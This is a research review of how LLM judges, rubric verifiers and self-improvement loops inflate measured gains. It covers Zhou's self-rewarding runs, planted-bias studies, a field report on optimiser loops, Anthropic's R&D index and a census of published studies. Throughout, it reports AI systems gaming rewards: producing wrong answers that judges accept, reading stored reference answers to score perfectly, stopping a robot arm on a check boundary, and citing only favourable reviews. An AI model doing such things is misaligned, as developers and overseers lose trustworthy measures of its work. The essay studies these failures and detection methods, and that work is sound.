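Zhou tested whether a model that learns from its own judgments becomes more accurate or only more persuasive. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and judged them without a reference answer. Each DPO pair consisted of an answer it accepted and one it rejected. After two rounds, a program compared the policy's final answers on 1,319 test questions with the answer key. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to this key, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor.

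The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three training runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between them grew from about 51 points to 74. In longer runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy showed no clear change. Policies from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points on a smaller test.

After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the result. They were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes.

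In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and training method but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap barely moved. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy didn't improve. This is strong evidence that the judge's reward caused the inflation. But even perfect feedback added only three points, so the policy could learn little in this setup, and the flat accuracy is weak evidence about what a judge's reward can achieve when there is more room to improve.

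### The same answers before other judges

Zhou then gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows results from one of the three runs. The last column is the percentage of right answers the judge accepts minus the percentage of wrong answers it accepts, so zero means it accepts both at the same rate.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Ability to tell right from wrong, in points |
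|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

The policy had never trained against Llama or Gemma, yet both accepted more of its wrong answers. The unanimous panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. The panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training, averaged over the three runs.

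Changing the judge still reduced the error. With accuracy near 20%, the rates in the table imply a measured gain of about 20 points with Qwen3-4B as the judge, about 12 with Gemma and about 5 with Llama. Auditing with Llama would have removed three quarters of the false gain, but a developer would still have reported a five-point improvement in a policy that had not improved.

Using the panel as the reward made the panel less reliable. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 56% of wrong answers before training and 85% after. Accuracy again stayed the same.

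### Where the inflation was small or absent

The 74-point gap comes from a setup that few developers would use. Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and asked it to return only a final answer and a short trace. This kept accuracy near 20% on questions that the same model, acting as a solver, got right 93% of the time. Zhou restricted the policy deliberately, because a policy that makes many mistakes gives a judge many chances to accept a wrong answer.

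When the policy could reason normally, its accuracy on a related set of questions was 84% before training, and the gap after training was only 8.6 points, measured in a single run. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so the gap was small mainly because the policy gave few wrong answers.

The policy started at 89% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, and the judge's pass rate ended about four points below the true accuracy. Zhou concludes that exposure depends mainly on how often the policy is wrong. This is plausible, but the comparisons changed more than the error rate. TruthfulQA covers a different subject, and normal reasoning gives the judge different text to read.

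The judge's strictness also affects the inflation, which was weaker when Llama 3.1 8B was both policy and judge. At the start, Llama accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B.

Gemma 3 12B was trained with itself as the judge in five runs that differed only in their random seed. Its pass rate started at about 65%, then rose to between 81% and 86% in three runs and ended at 60% and 64% in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five, so a single run could have shown either a serious problem or none. In the three runs where the pass rate rose, the share of answers that hit the length limit also rose, from 14% to at least 40%, so a preference for longer answers may have contributed to the higher pass rates.

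A programming experiment shows that the problem also occurs in models with reasoning switched on. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and then judged them. Selecting a program that the judge favoured, instead of one at random, raised the gap from 20 points to 59, but the share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Such gaps depend heavily on the prompt, however. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the same programs, the gap was −11 points under a strict instruction and 72 under a lenient one.

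### Making the judge answer first

Like GPT-4 in the MT-Bench study, Zhou's judge accepted wrong solutions to problems that it could solve. Telling it to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer when uncertain helped only a little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as correct only if the two matched. With this change, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the policy's solution throughout.

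Suppose the correct answer is 36 and the policy offers a neat calculation that ends in 42. A judge asked for a verdict may follow the calculation and accept it. A judge that first has to commit to an answer writes 36 and finds that it doesn't match. If its answer doesn't depend on the policy's solution, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

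where the accuracy is measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. For a judge that solves 93% of those questions, the limit is 7%. The 71.9% rate under the earlier instruction is far above it, which is good evidence that the judge's "own" solution was following the one it had been shown.

Hiding the policy's solution from the judge entirely worked equally well. The judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, before and after training. Zhou also used this hidden-solution check as the training reward, and it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented a false gain, but the policy's accuracy stayed almost flat.

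Some of the benefit may come from giving the judge more computation. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of an independent answer from the effect of more computation.

The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problem. In the programming experiment, committing first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64.

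This seriously limits self-rewarding loops, where the judge and the policy have the same ability. The mathematics judge could answer far more of the problems than the policy only because the policy could not reason. Zhou acknowledges that the method assumes the judge and the policy make largely independent errors.

The answers must also be easy to compare. Two numbers either match or don't, but two good explanations of why dough rises can use different words and mention different facts. Deciding whether they agree would require a judge, and in most training loops that judge would again be an LLM.

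### Training against a rubric

Rubrics can give a judge something definite to check when a question has no single correct answer. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, to mark answers against the rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of an audit panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in each field.

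With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450.

The researchers measured exploitation by comparing checkpoints 25 steps apart. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. If the new credits are worth 40 points and the panel unanimously rejects 26 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

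| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. Under the weak verifier, the rate in medicine for policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A rate of 65% doesn't mean that most of the reward was undeserved, because the rate excludes everything the verifier had already credited. The rate can also rise when real progress slows, because fewer of the new credits are then genuine, even if the verifier makes no more mistakes than before.

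When Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, they found three types of error that were roughly equally common. The verifier gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited something the answer had only implied, or accepted a related but different claim. In the dough example, a verifier might credit "yeast makes bread rise" for a criterion that asks how yeast produces gas. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same. Verifiers of different strength may therefore share weaknesses, as the judges in Zhou's experiments did.

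### How good is the reference?

The panel also consists of LLM judges, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. They measured agreement using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

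The experts' marks support the ranking of the two verifiers, but they don't show that the panel is better than GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the exploitation reported under the strong verifier may be the panel's error. The experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models, so the test also doesn't show how accurate the panel is on answers that training has shaped.

HealthBench provides another check, with medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.6%. These results support the finding that the weak verifier's later rewards were misleading. Both policies still scored higher than the original policy, although GPT-4.1 did the marking.

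The panel of three models also compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Rating without rubrics, from 1 to 7 | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
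| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore score higher by adding claims, even if some were false. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the number of incorrect claims rose with length, though they present this as a correlation, not proof of the cause.

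The rubric-free ratings aren't neutral either, because the prompt told the judges to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one and made conciseness one of the five qualities to rate. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer the training produced. On HealthBench questions, the same comparison was much closer, with overall ratings of 4.64 for the untrained model and 4.41 for the trained one. No physicians compared the two models' answers, and each configuration had only one training run.

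Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of training. The signal could save a developer many panel calls, but it can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers written to satisfy that rubric.

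### Planting a bias on purpose

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if a separate judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. If an answer about dough has an ordinary score of 0.6, adding "This is an excellent explanation" raises its reward to 1.1 in a run that rewards self-praise. The researchers recorded the ordinary score and the added reward separately, so they could see which of them training had increased.

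Qwen3-4B was trained with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and its ordinary score stalled or fell while its total reward rose. In the other two, the policy never found the bias, possibly because the feature was too rare in that kind of answer.

Exploitation began at very different times. On medical questions, the policy began to exploit blessings at step 68, favoured words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460. It exploited a feature sooner if, early in training, the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. This pattern rests on six runs, but a plausible explanation is that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers. This suggests that a bias towards length could be especially easy to exploit, since good answers are often longer.

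The researchers then tested the instruction-following policies on IFBench, which uses instructions with verifiable results, and on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Favoured words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The policy that had learned to praise itself did worst on IFBench and best on Arena-Hard. Its lead on Arena-Hard is tiny, but a developer who relied on that test would have missed an eight-point drop in instruction-following. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same habits as the planted biases did.

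They also built an LLM agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation by comparing early and late answers. The agent was given the total reward but not its two parts. The best version found exploitation in all six runs, and each time its estimate of the start was inside the reference interval or within six steps of it. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

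### Gains that survive an outside check

Rewards from a judge can also produce real improvements. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, training without a planted bias raised the IFBench score by 1.6 points, and training on medical questions raised HealthBench from 42.8 to 47.4. The IFBench gain is small but doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The HealthBench gain is larger, but the test resembles the training task and uses an LLM to grade answers against rubrics.

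The gain from AI feedback that Lee and colleagues measured is still the best evidence from human raters. It came from a single round of training, so it fits the early part of the curve Gao and colleagues found, where the reward model's score and true quality rise together.

Self-refinement has produced gains that a program could confirm. Xu and colleagues asked models to write a text containing about 30 given concepts, and checked by exact matching whether any were missing. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included them all rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, then levelled off as the model began to overlook the concepts still missing. In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, human scores kept rising along with GPT-3.5's own only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores either stopped rising after the first round or fell.

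## Reports from working improvement loops and from AI laboratories

In the optimisation experiments, researchers chose the judge, the task and often the bias they wanted to study. Loops in daily use have more parts that can go wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the engineer Vansh Wahi describes running such loops on contract review, compliance checks and code quality for several months in 2026.

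Most of these loops improved the instructions of an agent that reviews documents. One LLM diagnosed the agent's failures, a second proposed a small edit to its instructions, and a third approved or rejected the edit. A coordinating agent then reran the tests and kept the edit if the pass rate hadn't fallen. A simpler loop rewrote the instructions of an LLM judge of code quality and compared its scores with reference scores.

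### Eleven failures in four classes

Wahi lists eleven failures and sorts them by whether the score went wrong in the judge, the software around it, the reference labels, or the optimiser's response to all of these.

In most of its own errors, the judge failed to recognise what mattered. It gave a service that kept claiming memory without releasing it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. It praised another program's error handling as defensive, although the code silently discarded every error. In contract review, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause.

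The surrounding software caused different problems. One agent returned correct answers as a list, and the scoring program crashed because it was written to read a different structure. Another scoring program required at least 50% overlap between the words an agent quoted and the reference passage, so agents that quoted only the important sentence failed.

The reference labels were sometimes wrong too. A data-loading error marked a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent reported the missing clauses, this counted as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score by making the agent worse at its job.

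The fourth class is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. One optimiser had the agent write its explanations in vocabulary that the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. In some early tests, agents could reach stored results that contained the reference answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed that access. He discovered the problem because the agents had passed a case with a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. He now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

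A judge from another model family might have caught the favoured vocabulary, but it would have missed the wrong tax label if it had used the same labels. Two graders can therefore share errors through their data and software even if their models are unrelated.

### A broken prompt with a better score

In the clearest example, from an early prototype of the code-quality loop, the optimiser replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without the scores the software needed. The software reported no error and filled in a default score of 3 for every quality. The mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's scores and the reference scores, fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop kept the broken version.

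Suppose people score three programs 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge scores them 4, 4 and 5. The judge's errors are 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.33. Giving every program a 3 produces errors of 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. The constant score has the lower average error, although it carries no information about the programs. Testing whether the scores ranked the programs correctly would have exposed this fault, because a constant score can't rank them.

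Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the broken prompt, yet he counts it among the 13 changes that automatic checks blocked or reversed. His count may therefore overstate what the checks achieved.

### Six rounds of rewriting the judge

Wahi then tried to make the code-quality judge agree better with the reference scores for 54 repositories.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
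|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Written reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought no improvement. A final round changed only the order of the output, so that the judge had to give its reasons before its score. Wahi argues that a judge can fail to follow advice in a rubric but can't avoid a fixed order. A model that writes the score first may also spend the rest of its answer justifying it.

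The explanation is plausible, but the final judge matched only three more repositories than the original, and each figure comes from a single run. With so few repositories, the test could also have missed a small benefit from the earlier changes.

The reference scores are another weakness. Senior engineers scored 15 repositories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this puts an LLM in the position of authority he argues against.

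The mixture of labels also complicates his finding that the judge overfitted. He tuned the judge on 15 repositories, where it matched 80% of the human scores, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% of the scores in the full set. If those 15 were the ones the engineers had scored, the judge matched 12 of 15 human labels and 16 of 39 model-made ones. Overfitting or mistakes in the model's labels could explain the difference.

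### How much weight the field report bears

Wahi also reports a gain that he is prepared to defend. The loop used 81 of 100 contract cases for training and held out the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases, which he takes as evidence that the improvement generalised. However, 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case. An LLM judge scored both sets, so the held-out cases can help rule out memorisation but can't show whether the agent improved or just learned to score higher with this judge.

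His remedy is to let mechanical checks overrule the LLM that reviews proposed edits. In six of the 13 recorded interventions, this reviewer had approved edits that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence against relying on the reviewer alone, but it doesn't show how much the whole set of safeguards helped, because he reports no comparison with a loop that lacked them.

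The report has one author, and nobody outside can inspect the systems. The suites contain 9 to 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. All the agents and judges belong to one model family. Wahi came across the failures while pursuing other goals, so their number can't be used to estimate how common such failures are elsewhere. The cases of the wrong tax label and the default score are still persuasive evidence that these failures can happen in a working loop, because he traces each step from the fault to the harmful change. Showing that they can happen requires much less data than estimating how often they do.

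### When a judge only reports

These loops used the scores to choose which instructions to keep. Laboratories also use LLM judges just to describe what their systems can do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Claude's rising LLM-rated success rate on open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement.

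The distinction matters because a judge comes under direct optimisation pressure only when its scores are used to reward or select outputs. A judge used only for reporting can be just as biased, but no training step rewards the system for finding the judge's mistakes. The reporting judge's errors should therefore resemble those in the judging experiments more than those in Zhou's training runs, where a policy learned to produce wrong answers that its judge accepted.

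The separation isn't always complete. A system may have learned from a similar judge before the reporting began, and staff may start working towards a published figure if managers treat it as a target.

### What "Claude leads 26%" means

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a new measure of how much AI contributes to its own development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

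Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and notes that its own models made the ratings. The models rated 26% of the company's AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

The 26% measures AI's share of the work rather than its share of the progress. Suppose people lead 100 pieces of research, and agents then take on 35 small analyses that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 35 of 135 pieces, or 26%, although people still lead all of the original 100. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already raised this objection to such measures, arguing that having AI changes what work a company does.

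The 26% figure also depends on where the rater draws the line between close direction and supervision. At least 64% of the work was rated AL3, so moving one in ten of those pieces up a level would raise the figure to about 32%. A constant error of this kind can't explain the rise from below 1%, so the trend is more credible than the exact figure. The trend could still be misleading if the records changed, for example because agents began to document their own contributions in more detail.

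Claude's developer used its own models to rate Claude's role, but the experiments on self-preference may not apply here. They measured which answer a judge thinks is better, and recognising who led a piece of work is a different task. The direction of any bias is therefore an open question. Human raters could investigate this by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's ratings.

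Mint's account of the method mentions no such comparison. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Anthropic also planned to have outside evaluators monitor measures like this one, which would be a useful check, but the September figure came before that monitoring.

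### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic measurement, a survey of how staff used the company's models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions.

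METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff from August to October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate concerns how fast the models improve, not how much of the work Claude leads, so it doesn't validate the 26%. But the estimate draws on benchmark scores instead of Claude's ratings of work records, which avoids one weakness of the index.

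Since October 2025, those scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That attribution is much less certain than the change in the scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other explanations remain possible.

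In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's progress. Both figures could be right, because if tasks that once took 55% of the time became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the whole process would take about half as long.

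The benchmark estimate could also be too high. Infobae notes that the scores cover easily verified tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But company reports don't always exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

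Outsiders have METR's independent opinion, but they can't check most of its reasoning or reach their own conclusion, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

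### Research that experts could check

Kirgis and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that AI agents can carry out open-ended research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the model's paper as they would a conference submission.

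They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had debugged their computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, but they relied on hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions that the results didn't support. GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar weaknesses in a further run on one of the questions.

These results are compatible with the 26% figure, because an agent may complete most of a well-defined task under supervision and still be unable to decide which experiment would answer a research question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind.

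Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team published the expert reviews so that others could disagree.

Laboratories have released stronger models since then. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. These tasks differed from writing a conference paper, so the results don't show whether the newer models would pass the earlier test.

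### Automated reviewers of AI-written papers

Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents seek AI reviews while they worked. One reviewer was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and three others were outside tools. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer agent never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but it usually returned a "weak reject" where the experts were certain the paper should be rejected.

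The reviews didn't improve the research much. They listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this in their final reports, although the other reviewers had been much more critical. Using several reviewers offers little protection if the system under review can choose which review to emphasise.

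It is also unclear whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected almost any paper. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have agreed with the experts on both.

Agreement with human decisions can be misleading on larger samples too. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 25% of papers. A reviewer that rejected everything would therefore agree with a committee on about 75% of decisions, as often as the committees agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa distinguishes the two cases because it is about 0.33 for the committees and zero for the reviewer that always rejects.

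Submitting AI-written papers to human reviewers removes the dependence on an AI judge, but developers can still submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance. One of three manuscripts written by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, an automated paper-writing system, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. That result is easier to interpret because the number of submissions is known.

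Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive rapid progress if developers used it as a reward. Showing that it is reliable would require testing it on papers that experts accept as well as papers they reject. Developers would then need to repeat the test during training, as with any judge used as a reward.

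## A census of published self-improvement studies

Examples of failed loops and flattering reviews show what can go wrong, but not how many researchers use methods that would reveal these problems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, by Chen and colleagues, counts those methods in published work on recursive self-improvement, in which each gain is supposed to help the system make further gains.

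A search of the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2026 for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant returned 173 records, 106 posted since 1 September. A study was eligible if it ran a loop that proposed and kept changes to an AI system, tested the result and claimed an improvement. Surveys, position papers and pure theory did not qualify, but studies whose loops had failed did. That left 114 studies. The main counts cover the 90 in which the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving. The other 24 mention recursive self-improvement only as a motivation or a distant goal.

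The census is repeatable because it searches for a phrase, but it misses work that uses other words. Neither Zhou's self-play study nor *Self-Rewarding Language Models* is among the 173 records. Yang and colleagues survey a wider field, in which models gather training data, select it, learn from it and refine their answers. Automated evaluation guides all four stages, and they consider it essential because fixed benchmarks soon go out of date and human evaluation can't keep pace. Judges could be more common in that wider field, which the census doesn't measure.

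### Claims about the system and claims about the process

Chen and colleagues separate a claim about the final system, which they call a product claim, from claims about the process that produced it. If a self-improvement loop raises an agent's score from 50% to 60%, a sound audit of the first and last versions supports the claim that the agent is better. It doesn't show that the gain built up over several rounds or that a second run would reproduce it. To show that, researchers have to audit the versions in between and rerun the whole loop.

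The most ambitious claim is that the system has become better at improving itself. This is hard to test because the improver, the part that proposes modifications, changes along with the system it works on. In an example from Chen and colleagues, systems A and B both score zero, and any improver would raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. The remedy is to give both improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then audit what each produces.

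Researchers claim a better improver in 26 of the 90 studies. Twenty-three of these include some related comparison, but only four compare an earlier improver with a later one, using the same starting point and matched budgets. In one of the four, MetaRSI by Tan and colleagues, the original improver added 4.9 points to its copy of the system and the updated improver added 7.2.

### Who steers and who audits

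In 34 of the 90 studies (38%), the system's own judgment or a separate model judge helped steer the loop. Chen and colleagues count reward models as model judges, and some loops also used other signals. In 14 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests during the run. Eight of the 14 report no fixed outside reference for checking those changes, so a rising score could simply mean the standard had become easier.

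The audits depended heavily on the subject. Chen and colleagues call a domain verifiable if tests, exact answers, simulators, labels or physical measurements determine what is correct.

| What scored the audit | Verifiable domains (65 studies) | Open-ended or mixed domains (25 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Program execution, simulator or other environment | 33 | 0 |
| Reference labels | 24 | 0 |
| Human raters alone | 0 | 1 |
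| Model judge alone | 0 | 4 |
| Several kinds of grader | 4 | 15 |
| No audit beyond the development tasks | 4 | 5 |

In 57 of the 65 verifiable studies, the audit relied entirely on execution or reference labels. Most published self-improvement work therefore doesn't depend on an LLM judge to confirm its gains, and the risk of shared bias is concentrated in the remaining quarter or so of the literature.

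It is harder to say how serious the problem is in that quarter. Some of the 15 mixed audits combine reference labels with a model judge, some combine preference scores with a user study, and some use panels that contain the system's own evaluator. A model judge may have decided the main result in as few as 4 or as many as 19 of the 20 audits. Where a model judge was the only grader, it always came from another model family, but Zhou's experiments showed that judges from other families can accept many of the same wrong answers.

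Verifiable tasks have weaknesses too. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop by Jiaming Wang that accepted a new skill only after it passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. The robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. One check counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop the arm exactly on that boundary.

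### Separate tests and repeated runs

A suitable grader doesn't help much if the test questions have already influenced the loop. In 54 of the 90 studies (60%), the researchers evaluated the system on tasks that had played no part in any selection, including the choice of checkpoint. Another 27 had a weaker separation: 14 reused the evaluation tasks for some selection, 5 held out only part of the main result, and 8 didn't explain how the tasks related to the loop. The remaining 9 had no evaluation beyond the development tasks.

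Only 20 studies (22%) ran the full loop at least twice and audited the results. Another 66 reported a single run or didn't give the number of runs. Repeating a loop is expensive when every run trains a model, but a single result can be misleading. In MedForge-RSI, a loop for detecting faked medical images, the best single-run result often failed to recur with a different random seed.

Chen and colleagues also coded 20 established self-improvement studies that another survey had picked to represent different ways of updating a system. The results were similar: 45% had separate test tasks and 25% had audited reruns. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* met the stricter standard for test separation. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* met it only partly, because it compared length-control settings on the same benchmark it used to report the gain. The 20 studies are not a random sample, so the percentages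 don't describe self-improvement research in general, but they suggest that the gaps are not limited to the rush of papers in autumn 2026.

### The AI coder's mistakes

An LLM-based assistant first read the full text of each study and proposed a code for each of 30 items, citing the supporting passage. A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader, who did not know which codes came from the assistant, sided with the human in 174 of these cases and with the assistant in 3.

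If the third reader was right, the assistant got about 81% of the codes correct. Agreement varied greatly between items, however.

| Item | Agreement between assistant and human | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving | 97% | 0.91 |
| Verifiable, open-ended or mixed domain | 97% | 0.90 |
| Two or more audited reruns | 97% | 0.87 |
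| Type of audit grader | 63% | 0.53 |
| Test tasks unused for selection | 67% | 0.36 |
| Whether and how the evaluator changed | 73% | 0.20 |

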